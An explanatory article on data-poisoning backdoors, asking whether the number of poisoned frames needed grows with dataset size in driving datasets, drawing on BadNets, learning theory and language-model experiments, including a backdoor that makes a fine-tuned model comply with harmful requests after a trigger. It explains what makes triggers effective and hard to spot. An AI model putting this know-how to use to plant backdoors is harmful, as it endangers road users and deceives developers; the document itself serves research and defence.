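# How many poisoned frames a backdoor needs in large driving datasets

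## Poisoned frames, poisoning rates and poison counts

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker usually plants it by data poisoning, which means altering some of the training examples so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. Developers can usually detect availability poisoning through routine accuracy checks, but a backdoored model can pass them.

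Camera-based driving software learns from recordings of public roads, where anyone can put up a sticker, and the largest datasets contain far more frames than people could review. If the number of altered frames an attack needs grows in proportion to the dataset, a larger dataset is harder to poison. If that number stays constant, size gives no such protection, and a few hundred altered frames are harder to find among billions than among thousands.

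### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, a classic early road example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a small picture, about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign, onto the lower part of stop signs and changed the label to "speed limit". They trained separate models with a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as the trigger. The models classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a model trained without poisoned images. The bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by twelve points, which a careful tester might have caught.

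Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence, but it showed that a trigger learned from digital edits can also work as a physical object.

The attacker in *BadNets* is the firm that trains the model for a customer, so it controls the whole process. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control. The number of frames an attack needs matters most for a weaker attacker, who can alter only some of the data. An insider at a labelling firm can also set the labels, but someone who leaves an object by the roadside has to accept whatever label the developer's annotators give it. The literature calls the second case a clean-label attack, and NIST notes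 that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples.

### How a recorded frame becomes a training sample

Most of the video that cars record never becomes labelled training data. To build the public dataset *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two cars through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras taking 12 images a second. They picked out 1,000 interesting scenes by hand, each 20 seconds long. A short continuous recording like this is called a clip, and selecting data, removing duplicates and reweighting what remains is called curation. They took two keyframes a second from each clip, and annotators gave the objects in every keyframe a class and a three-dimensional box. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) labels fewer frames, with full annotations only on the middle frame of each 20-second sequence.

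A poisoned frame is a training image that shows the trigger and carries the attacker's label. A sticker that a passing camera happens to film therefore produces one only if somebody selects the clip, the sampling lands on a frame where the sticker is visible, and the label comes out the way the attacker wants. A frame that shows the trigger by chance and has its correct label, such as a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow note on it labelled "stop sign", is a clean counterexample.

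The training algorithm processes the labelled frames in batches, typically of 10 to 1,000 examples according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. For each batch, the model makes predictions, a loss function measures how far they are from the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and a training run may last many epochs.

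Each epoch passes over every poisoned frame once, however much clean data surrounds it. Adding clean data spaces the poisoned frames further apart. With 250 poisoned frames and batches of 100, the average batch contains one poisoned frame if the dataset has 25,000 frames. If it has a billion, only about one batch in 40,000 contains one. Much of the disagreement about rates and counts is over whether that spacing matters.

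The models are mostly object detectors. An image classifier gives one label for a whole picture, while a detector outputs a set of boxes with a score for each class. If every class score for a box is low, the detector in effect treats that box as background (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026, *BadDet+*). This allows two main kinds of backdoor. A misclassification attack makes the detector give the wrong class to an object that carries the trigger, as with the stop sign. To prepare a poisoned frame for this attack, the attacker can change the class of one box. A disappearance attack makes the detector miss the object altogether, and the attacker can prepare a frame for it by deleting the object's box. All the other labels in the frame can stay correct, and there may be many of them. The average nuScenes keyframe has 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles.

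Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, because reading a speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign doesn't show that the attack worked. For detectors, researchers count objects instead of images. This can overstate the attack's effect, because a detector may put two boxes on one sign, one with the false class and one with the true class. Dunnett and colleagues tested an older misclassification attack on traffic signs with Faster R-CNN, the detector design that *BadNets* had used. The attack success rate was 96%, but the detector still found the true class on 86% of the same signs, so a car using it might still have stopped.

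### What to divide by

The poison count *k* is the number of poisoned frames in the training set, and the poisoning rate is *k*/*N*, where *N* is the size of the training set. This definition is incomplete until we specify what *N* counts.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 images containing 2 million labelled objects, and 5,000 of the images show a stop sign. An attacker puts a sticker on one stop sign in each of 250 images and changes that sign's label.

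| Denominator | Size | Poisoning rate for *k* = 250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All training images | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| Images that show a stop sign | 5,000 | 5% |
| All labelled objects | 2,000,000 | 0.0125% |

The largest of these rates is 400 times the smallest, and the attack is the same in every row.

All three conventions, or close relatives of them, are in use. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced 71 daisy pictures in a set of flower photographs with poisoned ones. That was 10% of the daisy class but 1.8% of the training set, and they gave the two figures separate names. At the same 10% setting, the count ranged from 67 images for sunflowers to 98 for dandelions. Among detector papers, *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) divides the number of modified images by the number of training images, while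 *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) defines its rate over individual objects. When Dunnett and colleagues compared such attacks, they found another variant, in which the "rate" was the probability of adding a triggered object to an empty cell of a grid laid over the image.

Papers also differ, to a smaller extent, on whether poisoned examples count towards *N*. In the definition in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), poisoned examples replace clean ones, so *N* does not change. *PiDAn* (2022) divides by the genuine examples only, so a rate of 50% means that a third of the final training set is poisoned. The difference is negligible for a few hundred poisoned frames in a million.

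In driving data, the poisoning rate also depends on which unit is counted. nuScenes has 1.4 million camera images, 40,000 annotated keyframes and 1.4 million boxes. If an attacker altered one view in each of 250 keyframes, one paper could fairly report that 0.6% of keyframes were poisoned and another that 0.02% of images were.

Stating the count avoids most of this, but the count doesn't show how similar the frames are. A camera that takes 12 images a second records 250 frames in about 21 seconds, and if the car is waiting at a junction, those frames will be nearly identical. A model may learn much less from them than from 250 different scenes. The effective poison count is therefore the number of poisoned frames that reach training, adjusted for repetition and for how similar the frames are to one another.

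### Two rules for how the required count grows

Let *k*\* be the smallest poison count that produces a reliable backdoor, say one with an attack success rate of 90%. Under the fraction rule, *k*\* grows in proportion to the dataset size *N*, so an attacker who needs to poison 1% of a small dataset also needs to poison 1% of a large one. Under the count rule, *k*\* stays roughly constant as *N* grows.

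In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules, a constant count and a fixed fraction, for language models. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every dataset size they tried. Documents differ from camera frames, so there is no reason to expect the number itself to carry over to driving. Here, 250 is a placeholder for the constant and 1% for the fraction.

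| Training set (*N*) | Frames needed if the rule is 1% | Frames needed if the rule is 250 | 250 frames as a rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 250 | 0.000025% |

With these numbers, the count rule is harder for the attacker than the fraction rule in datasets smaller than 25,000 frames, and easier in larger ones. At a billion frames, the attacker needs 10 million poisoned frames under the fraction rule. At two keyframes a second from one camera, that is about 1,400 hours of driving, all showing the trigger and wrongly labelled. An attacker would probably have to run a good part of the data operation to manage that. Under the count rule, the attacker needs only about two minutes of driving, which one person in the right job might be able to insert. As Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker also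 gets more chances to insert poisoned data as a dataset grows, while the amount needed hardly changes.

The truth could also lie between the two. If *k*\* grew with the square root of *N*, for instance, an attacker who needed 100 frames in a dataset of 10,000 would need about 32,000 in a dataset of a billion, or only 0.003% of the total. A required rate that falls as datasets grow is therefore not enough to establish the count rule. One also has to check whether the count rises, and how fast.

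Most of the older literature cannot show whether a dataset ten times larger would need ten times as many poisoned images or the same number, because a typical paper used one dataset of one size. With *N* fixed, the poisoning rate and the poison count are the same quantity in different units. Gu and colleagues varied the proportion of poisoned images in a single set of handwritten digits and reported that 10% was enough. They did not state how many traffic-sign images they had poisoned. The same ambiguity persists in more recent work such as *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on detectors, which reports that success levels off once the poisoning rate passes 0.9%.

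Earlier work also tended to describe poisoning as a share of the training set. Much of it aimed to ruin a model's general performance, and a share is a sensible unit for that because the poisoned examples compete with clean ones over the same ordinary inputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, noted that previous studies mostly assumed an attacker with a significant proportion of the training set, such as 20%. They reported their own results as counts. In a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images, five poisoned examples were enough when the trigger was one particular input image, and about 50 when it was a visual pattern such as a pair of glasses, with success above 90%.

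Fifty in 600,000 is 0.008%, roughly a thousandth of the rate in the digit experiment. That gap does not clearly support the count rule, because the two experiments differ in task, trigger and model as well as in *N*. Truong and colleagues also warn that results from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers have no common method of poisoning. Some papers, including *TransCAB* (2022), give both the count and the rate. In *TransCAB*, 20 poisoned images out of 14,041, or 0.14%, gave a success rate above 80% against a detector. Having both figures makes the attack easier to picture, but the result still covers only one dataset size.

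To tell the rules apart, an experimenter has to keep the trigger and the model the same and vary *k* and *N* separately. Suppose 500 poisoned frames among 50,000 produce a working backdoor, and the experimenter adds 450,000 clean frames and trains again. The backdoor should work about as well as before if the count rule holds. If the fraction rule holds, it should fail until the poison count is raised to about 5,000.

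## Why more clean data may or may not weaken a trigger

Adding 450,000 clean frames to a poisoned dataset weakens a backdoor only if those frames change the part of the model that detects the trigger. Frames that don't show the trigger barely affect that part, and this is the main theoretical reason to expect the count rule. The argument fails when clean frames do show the trigger, and it needs qualification even when they don't.

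### The gradient argument

Take a deliberately simple model in which one internal number, *a*, equals 1 when a frame shows the trigger and 0 when it doesn't. The model multiplies *a* by a weight *w* and adds the result to *s*, its score for the attacker's label. Training adjusts *w* according to the gradient of the loss *L*, which is how much the loss would change if *w* changed slightly:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*s*) × *a*

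1. A clean frame without the trigger has *a* = 0. Its gradient for *w* is therefore zero, however badly the model handles the rest of the frame, and it leaves *w* where it was.
2. A poisoned frame has *a* = 1. If the score for the attacker's label is too low, the update raises *w*.
3. Each epoch contains *k* of these upward updates, whatever the size of *N*.
4. Once the model confidently gives poisoned frames the attacker's label, ∂*L*/∂*s* approaches zero and *w* stops growing. Clean frames without the trigger do nothing to bring it back down.

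With batches of 100, each poisoned frame contributes a hundredth of its gradient to one update per epoch. To a first approximation, 250 poisoned frames therefore raise *w* by the same amount per epoch whether the dataset has 25,000 frames or a billion, which is the count rule.

With more clean data, the model trains on poisoned frames the same total number of times only if the number of epochs stays the same. Suppose a developer fixes the number of training steps at 2,500. With batches of 100, training would cover a dataset of 25,000 frames ten times, but only 0.025% of a dataset of a billion frames. With the larger dataset, the model would most likely never train on any of the 250 poisoned frames.

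Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it removes a millionth of *w* per step, then *w* mostly reflects the last million steps or so. In the billion-frame dataset, where one batch in 40,000 contains a poisoned frame, a million steps include about 25 poisoned frames. Adding clean frames would spread the poisoned ones out further, so a million steps would include fewer of them. In a long enough run, *w* therefore depends on the poisoning rate.

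In a real network, the weights that respond to a yellow sticker also respond a little to yellow cars and road markings, so ordinary frames give *a* a small value instead of exactly zero, and each one moves *w* slightly. These movements may largely cancel, but across a billion frames even a slight bias against the attacker's label could outweigh 250 poisoned frames.

### When clean frames show the trigger

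A clean counterexample has *a* = 1 and the correct label, so it lowers *w* about as forcefully as a poisoned frame raises it. If a fraction *q* of clean frames shows the trigger, a dataset with *N* clean frames contains *Nq* counterexamples. Among all the frames that show the trigger, the share with the attacker's label is

*k* / (*k* + *Nq*)

For 250 poisoned frames among a billion clean ones, the result depends heavily on how common the trigger is:

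| Clean frames that show the trigger (*q*) | Clean counterexamples | Share with the attacker's label | Poison count needed for a 90% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 71% | 900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% | 90,000 |

The share matters because a model that can't otherwise distinguish poisoned frames from counterexamples minimises the usual classification loss by giving the attacker's label a probability equal to the share. At 71% it would predict the attacker's label, and at 2.4% it would ignore the trigger.

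To keep the share at some level *S*, the attacker needs *k* = *Nq* × *S*/(1 − *S*), which grows in proportion to *N*. The attacker also needs some minimum number of frames to teach the model the trigger. If that minimum is 250, it determines how many frames the attacker needs until the counterexamples outnumber it. That happens at 2.5 billion frames for a trigger that appears in one clean frame in 10 million, and at 25 million frames for a trigger that appears in one in 100,000. A pattern that never occurs on the road would thus follow the count rule at any dataset size, while an everyday object such as a traffic cone would follow the fraction rule in any large dataset.

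This is an illustration, not a measured law. It assumes that every frame has equal weight in training, that the trigger looks the same in poisoned and clean frames, and that the model cannot use the surroundings to tell the two groups apart. If the poisoned cones all stand in an odd arrangement, the model may learn the arrangement instead, and ordinary cones would then no longer be counterexamples. What counts as a counterexample also depends on the attack. If the backdoor concerns stop signs with a yellow note, a yellow note on a lamp post is not a counterexample.

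An attacker can make a trigger rare in clean data by combining common objects. If two objects each appear in one frame in 100,000, and do so independently, they appear together in one frame in 10 billion. A billion clean frames would then probably contain no counterexample. Objects on roads tend to cluster, so the combination would usually be more frequent than this, but it can still be far rarer than either object alone.

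### Spare capacity

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves a version of the count rule. In its setting, a model sorts inputs into two classes, and the trigger never changes an input's true class. The attacker takes random examples of one class, adds the trigger, relabels them as the other class and puts them into the training set. The learner then picks any model that fits the whole training set without error.

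Their central quantity is memorization capacity. It is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a type of model can attach arbitrary labels while it still classifies essentially all ordinary data correctly. If the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, some trigger works, and the number of poisoned examples that suffices is, up to a constant factor,

(1/ε) × (*V* + ln(1/δ))

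Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker will accept failure, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. *V* is the VC dimension, which measures a model type's flexibility by the largest number of points it can label in every possible combination. The formula does not include the number of clean examples because the poisoned examples form a small learning problem of their own. A model that fits all of them will probably give the attacker's chosen output on most other triggered inputs.

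If the capacity is zero, no number of poisoned examples is enough. A linear classifier has zero capacity if its boundary passes through the origin and its clean data fill a convex region on both sides of it, because any shift of the boundary would misclassify some clean data. If the clean data instead occupy only *s* of *d* dimensions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*, and the attacker can use the empty dimensions. With enough of them, a randomly chosen trigger works, so the attacker need not know what the data look like. Large neural networks can memorise randomly assigned labels, so they almost certainly have spare capacity.

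The theorem is less alarming for driving data than it looks. Memorization capacity requires the model to mislabel triggered inputs while agreeing with the true labels on essentially all clean data. This is possible only if triggered inputs have probability zero in the clean data, which amounts to assuming *q* = 0, so the theorem doesn't cover the traffic cone. The learner must also fit every training label perfectly, and a developer who trains for one or two epochs on imperfect annotations doesn't come close to doing so.

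The constant can also be very large. A linear classifier for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and a VC dimension of 3,073. With ε at 10% and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 31,000 poisoned examples before multiplying by an unknown constant factor. For a driving network with millions of weights, the number could exceed the size of many datasets. The theorem shows that a constant can exist, but an attacker could not use it to choose a poison count.

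### A bound that worsens as the rate falls

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, worked with the poisoning rate, which they write as ρ. The attacker shifts each poisoned input by a fixed amount and gives it the target label. For a trigger that moves inputs in a direction clean data never use, their upper bound reduces to

error on triggered inputs ≤ (average error on the poisoned distribution) / ρ

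Both errors measure the distance from the best possible predictor. Dividing by ρ covers the attacker's worst case, in which all of the model's error falls on the poisoned examples. If the average error is 0.1% and the poisoning rate is 1%, the error on triggered inputs is at most 10%. With 250 poisoned frames in a million, the bound is 400%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

This does not establish the fraction rule, because the attack may still succeed when the upper bound on the attacker's error is too large to be useful. The average error also usually falls as the dataset grows. With ρ = *k*/*N*, the bound is *N* times the average error, divided by *k*. If the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, the attacker can keep the guarantee by increasing *k* in proportion to √*N*, which lies between the two rules. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, a constant *k* is enough.

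When clean data do vary in the trigger's direction, the bound has a second term. For this case, Wang and colleagues also prove that the attacker's error cannot fall below a level that depends on how densely clean examples populate the region around triggered inputs. This lower bound is the continuous counterpart of the clean-counterexample formula, with density in place of *q*.

For normally distributed data and a fixed poisoning rate, the trigger also has to grow with the dataset, in proportion to √(ln *N*), so going from 10,000 examples to a billion raises the required size by only half. In an unused direction, a trigger of any size works. Both results assume that the poisoning rate stays above zero as the dataset grows, but if the number of poisoned examples is constant, the rate shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues leave that case open and conjecture that the answer depends on the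 clean data and the learning algorithm.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, an example they mention, shows why the number of poisoned images needed might depend on the algorithm. It labels an image by a vote among the *m* most similar training images. If nothing in the clean data resembles the triggered images, slightly more than *m*/2 poisoned images are enough to decide the vote in a dataset of any size. But if the developer increases *m* in proportion to *N*, the number of poisoned images the attacker needs grows in proportion too.

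### When one poisoned example is enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can suffice, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. Their simplest case is a linear classifier, a list of weights *f* that multiplies each input *x* and classifies it by the sign of the total, *f*·*x*. Training minimises

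½‖*f*‖² + *C* × Σ max(0, 1 − *y* *f*·*x*)

where *y* is the label, +1 or −1. The first part penalises large weights, and the second adds up the errors on all the training examples. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example, *x*ₚ, of length *r* in that direction with the label +1. The attack works with high probability if

*r* > ½(*nτR* + √(*n*²*τ*²*R*² + 4/*C*))

The symbols mean the following:

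- *r* is the length of the poisoned example when its numbers are treated as a vector. For an image, it is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.
- *n* is the number of clean training examples, which is practically *N* when there is only one poisoned example.
- *R* is the length of the longest clean example.
- *τ* (tau) limits how closely any clean example lines up with the poisoned one. It is an upper limit on the size of the cosine of the angle between them, so zero would mean that they are all perpendicular. The attacker chooses it large enough for the limit to hold with high probability.
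- *C* sets how much training errors matter relative to the penalty on large weights.

The proof is a rigorous form of the gradient argument. Suppose training ended with a classifier for which *f*·*x*ₚ is less than 1, so that the poisoned example still contributes to the loss. Peinemann and colleagues measure the gradient in the direction of *x*ₚ. The weight penalty contributes less than 1. Each clean example contributes at most *CτRr*, so even if all of them oppose the poisoned example, together they contribute at most *CnτRr*. The poisoned example contributes −*Cr*². If

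1 + *CnτRr* − *Cr*² < 0

the gradient isn't zero, training could still have reduced the loss, and the classifier was not the optimum after all. Solving this inequality for *r* gives the condition above.

For large *n*, the condition is close to *r* > *nτR*. The attacker needs only one example, but its required length grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a *τ* of about 0.09 holds with 99% probability. The guarantee then requires a poisoned example more than 4,500 times as long as the longest clean image.

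The exception is a direction in which every clean example is zero, such as a pixel that is always black. There *τ* is effectively zero, and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, which does not contain *n*. The poisoned linear model also behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary data. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an input that was zero in every clean example, and the two models' predictions on 100 test samples were identical to two decimal places.

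In practice, the attack needed much less than the general guarantee requires. The experiment used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, divided into vehicles and animals. A poisoned example no longer than the longest clean image was enough to make the neural network give the attacker's label to every triggered test image. The proof assumes that every clean example opposes the poisoned one as strongly as possible, and real examples evidently don't.

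The theorem for neural networks needs stronger assumptions, including very wide layers and weights that stay near their random starting values. The attacker must also know the architecture, the training method and the size of the dataset. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a developer would notice the poisoned example.

### What bounded pixel values imply

A sticker can change an image's vector of pixel values only by a limited amount, because each value has a maximum and the sticker covers only some of the pixels. If it covers 1% of the image, the change is at most a tenth as long as the vector for the brightest possible image. Peinemann and colleagues scale the trigger up again at test time. On CIFAR-10, the change they added to each test image was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which no physical object could produce.

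With *r* limited in this way, an attacker can only add more poisoned examples. The consequence for the count is an inference from the proof, not one of its stated results. Replacing the single example with *k* identical copies multiplies its contribution to the gradient by *k*, and the condition becomes

*k* > *nτR*/*r* + 1/(*Cr*²)

The first term grows with the dataset, so it requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data. If clean data have no component in the trigger's direction, that term disappears, and the constant second term requires only a fixed number of poisoned examples. With *r* equal to *R* and *τ* at 0.09, the first term alone requires a poison count of 9% of *n*. That is pessimistic compared with the CIFAR-10 result, where one poisoned example in 50,000 was enough, although with an oversized trigger at test time.

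The second term is constant only because this loss adds up the errors. If a developer averages them instead and keeps the weight penalty at a fixed strength λ, *C* is effectively 1/(λ*n*), and the second term becomes λ*n*/*r*². It then grows with the dataset too because, as in the weight-decay example, the penalty stays fixed while the poisoned examples become a smaller share of the data. How much this matters for a real driving model depends on whether training runs long enough for the penalty to take full effect.

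Every pixel in a road image is probably used, apart from those that show the car's own bonnet or the edge of the lens, so any gap has to be among the features that the network builds from pixels. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses how learning such features changes how strong a trigger the attacker needs. It compares a linear classifier with a model that adds one squared feature pointing at the trigger. As the poisoning rate falls, the required trigger strength grows as the rate to the power −1/2 for the linear classifier and −1/4 for the model with the learned feature.

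If an attacker keeps 250 poisoned frames while the dataset grows from a million frames to a billion, the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 1,000. The trigger then has to be about 32 times stronger for the linear model and 5.6 times stronger for the other model. On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 15% of the time without feature learning and 97% of the time with it.

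Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found in language models. It explains why networks are easier to poison than linear models, but it does not imply a constant count. If the trigger's strength is fixed, as it is for a sticker, both formulas require a fixed poisoning rate, and feature learning only lowers that rate. The theory also describes clean data that vary in the trigger's direction, and their experiments used rates of 1% and above, far higher than a few hundred frames in a billion.

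An attacker who can edit training images might try to compensate by making the trigger stronger in training than it will be on the road. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) showed that, with the test trigger fixed, the attack success rate rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then declines. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so easy to classify that the model can fit them with very little weight on the trigger, too little for the weaker trigger on the road to activate the backdoor. They proved this for linear models and observed the same pattern in an image network with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger and 5% of the data poisoned.

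By their formula for the squared loss, if the attacker chooses the best training strength, the model's learned response to the trigger is roughly proportional to the square root of the poisoning rate. A hundred times more clean data would therefore cut even this peak response to about a tenth. The response is greatest in directions where clean data vary least, so an unusual pattern is again the attacker's best option.

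### Damage to ordinary performance

The poisoning rate is more clearly the right measure when the question is how much poisoning harms a model on ordinary inputs. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with different proportions of corrupted data. They measured the rise in perplexity on clean text, which reflects how much worse a model has become at predicting the next word. The rise was roughly proportional to the poisoning rate raised to a power that varied with model size and training length. They did not test whether any backdoor worked.

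In a model where everything varies smoothly, that power would normally be 2, so halving the poisoning rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues explain other powers with a solvable model in which each example informs only one of many coordinates. If a coordinate receives only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the poisoning rate determines how many coordinates this happens to. If every coordinate receives many clean examples, they dilute the poisoned ones. For one choice of how often extreme values occur, the damage grows as the square root of the poisoning rate when each coordinate has few clean examples, and in direct proportion to the rate when each has many.

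A trigger that never appears in clean data resembles a coordinate with no clean examples, so average damage can shrink while the backdoor survives. If the poisoned share of a dataset falls from 1% to 250 frames in a billion, damage proportional to that share falls by a factor of 40,000. A developer comparing accuracy on ordinary frames would almost certainly not notice the remaining damage, whether or not the trigger still worked.

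## Language-model experiments that vary count and dataset size separately

Theory doesn't show which of the two rules is right, and the largest experiments that separately vary the poison count and the amount of clean data use language models. A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer pretrains it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it should have.

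### 250 documents at every dataset size

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. At the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and on twice that much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination with three random seeds.

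The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, which was a fixed string. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. Researchers can measure this behaviour at any point in pretraining, but they can measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them.

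The measure was perplexity. If a model gives probability *p*ₜ to the *t*-th token of a text with *T* tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict, on average, as draws from 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and calculated the difference in perplexity. They counted a difference above 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded from about that point.

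The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size and dataset size, and the difference in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When two models had trained on the same number of poisoned documents, their perplexity had usually risen by similar amounts, although the larger model had by then trained on far more clean text.

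These results rule out the fraction rule over this range, as well as many of the possibilities between the two rules. If 100 documents were too few among 6 billion tokens and 250 were enough among 260 billion, the required count grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the dataset grew by a factor of 43. A count proportional to dataset size would also have grown by a factor of 43, and one proportional to its square root would have grown by a factor of 6.6.

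However, the models also grew by a factor of about 22, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. Their size may have offset a weakening of the attack by the additional clean data. For any one model size, the amount of text varied only fourfold. Over that range, a bound of 2.5 still excludes the fraction rule but not the square-root rule, which predicts a factor of 2. The case for a constant count in a fixed model therefore depends on how closely the learning curves agree, and on fine-tuning experiments that covered a wider range.

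### Poisoned batches and gradient steps

To study what else affects the count, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its pretraining, adding a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger phrase of three Latin-sounding words. In each poisoned sample, they inserted the phrase at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

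The runs used poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Runs with different rates reached similar attack success rates once they had processed the same number of poisoned samples. It also made little difference whether every batch contained poison or only every second or fifth one.

The model did need more poisoned samples in total when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and a batch provides one step however much poison it contains. In another test, about four batches made up entirely of poisoned samples were enough for a high success rate. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is over 4,000 poisoned samples in about four steps.

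The optimiser may explain this result, though they did not test that. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A weight that only the trigger activates has zero gradient for long stretches. When a poisoned batch arrives, the division largely cancels out the size of the new gradient, so one poisoned example in a batch moves the weight about as far as a hundred would. Spreading poisoned examples thinly across batches would then barely weaken the attack, and crowding them into a few batches would waste them.

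In the four-batch test, Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean training before poisoning by starting from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. They held constant the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The backdoor formed after about the same number of poisoned batches each time.

### A hundred times more clean data

The fine-tuning experiments come closest to a direct test, because the model and the trigger stay fixed while the amount of clean data varies. Souly and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. For each poisoned example, they added an example that refused a harmful request without the trigger, and they filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions. As the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000,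 the relation between the number of poisoned examples and the attack's success rate barely changed.

They repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The batch size was one and no example appeared twice, so the poison count equaled the number of updates on poisoned data. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success. The fraction rule would have required 100 times as many poisoned examples for the largest dataset as for the smallest, and the square-root rule 10 times as many.

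The learning rate affected the required number of poisoned examples more than dataset size did. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the service's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Attacks on Llama also required more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The required number therefore depends on the training recipe, even for the same model and trigger.

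The order of the examples also mattered, and random mixing worked best for the attacker. Poison placed at the start of Llama's fine-tuning was mostly ineffective, because backdoors can fade during clean training. When placed at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate was constant, but not if it declined towards zero. With the poison at the end, more clean data did raise the required count. The attack needed more poisoned examples after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless ones than after 1,000, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. An attacker whose frames arrive in one late delivery of driving data could face the same problem, unless the developer shuffles the new data in with the old and retrains.

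### A fitted curve for the required count

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas that describe the fine-tuning results. For language switching in GPT-3.5, with *n* training examples of which *k* are poisoned, they obtained

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Taking logarithms makes the formula easier to read:

ln(1/success rate) = 0.9^*k* × ln(*n*/2)

The left side is zero when the attack always works. Each additional poisoned example reduces it by 10%, and a larger dataset only raises the starting point, ln(*n*/2). Solving for the poison count gives

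*k* = ln[ln(*n*/2) / ln(1/success rate)] / ln(1/0.9)

The dataset size is inside two logarithms, so the required count grows roughly as log log *n*, which is extremely slow. For 80% success, ln(1/0.8) is 0.223, and the formula gives the following counts:

| Training examples (*n*) | ln(*n*/2) | Poisoned examples for 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 10.8 | 37 |
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 43 |

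A similar formula for Llama gives about 30, 34 and 38.

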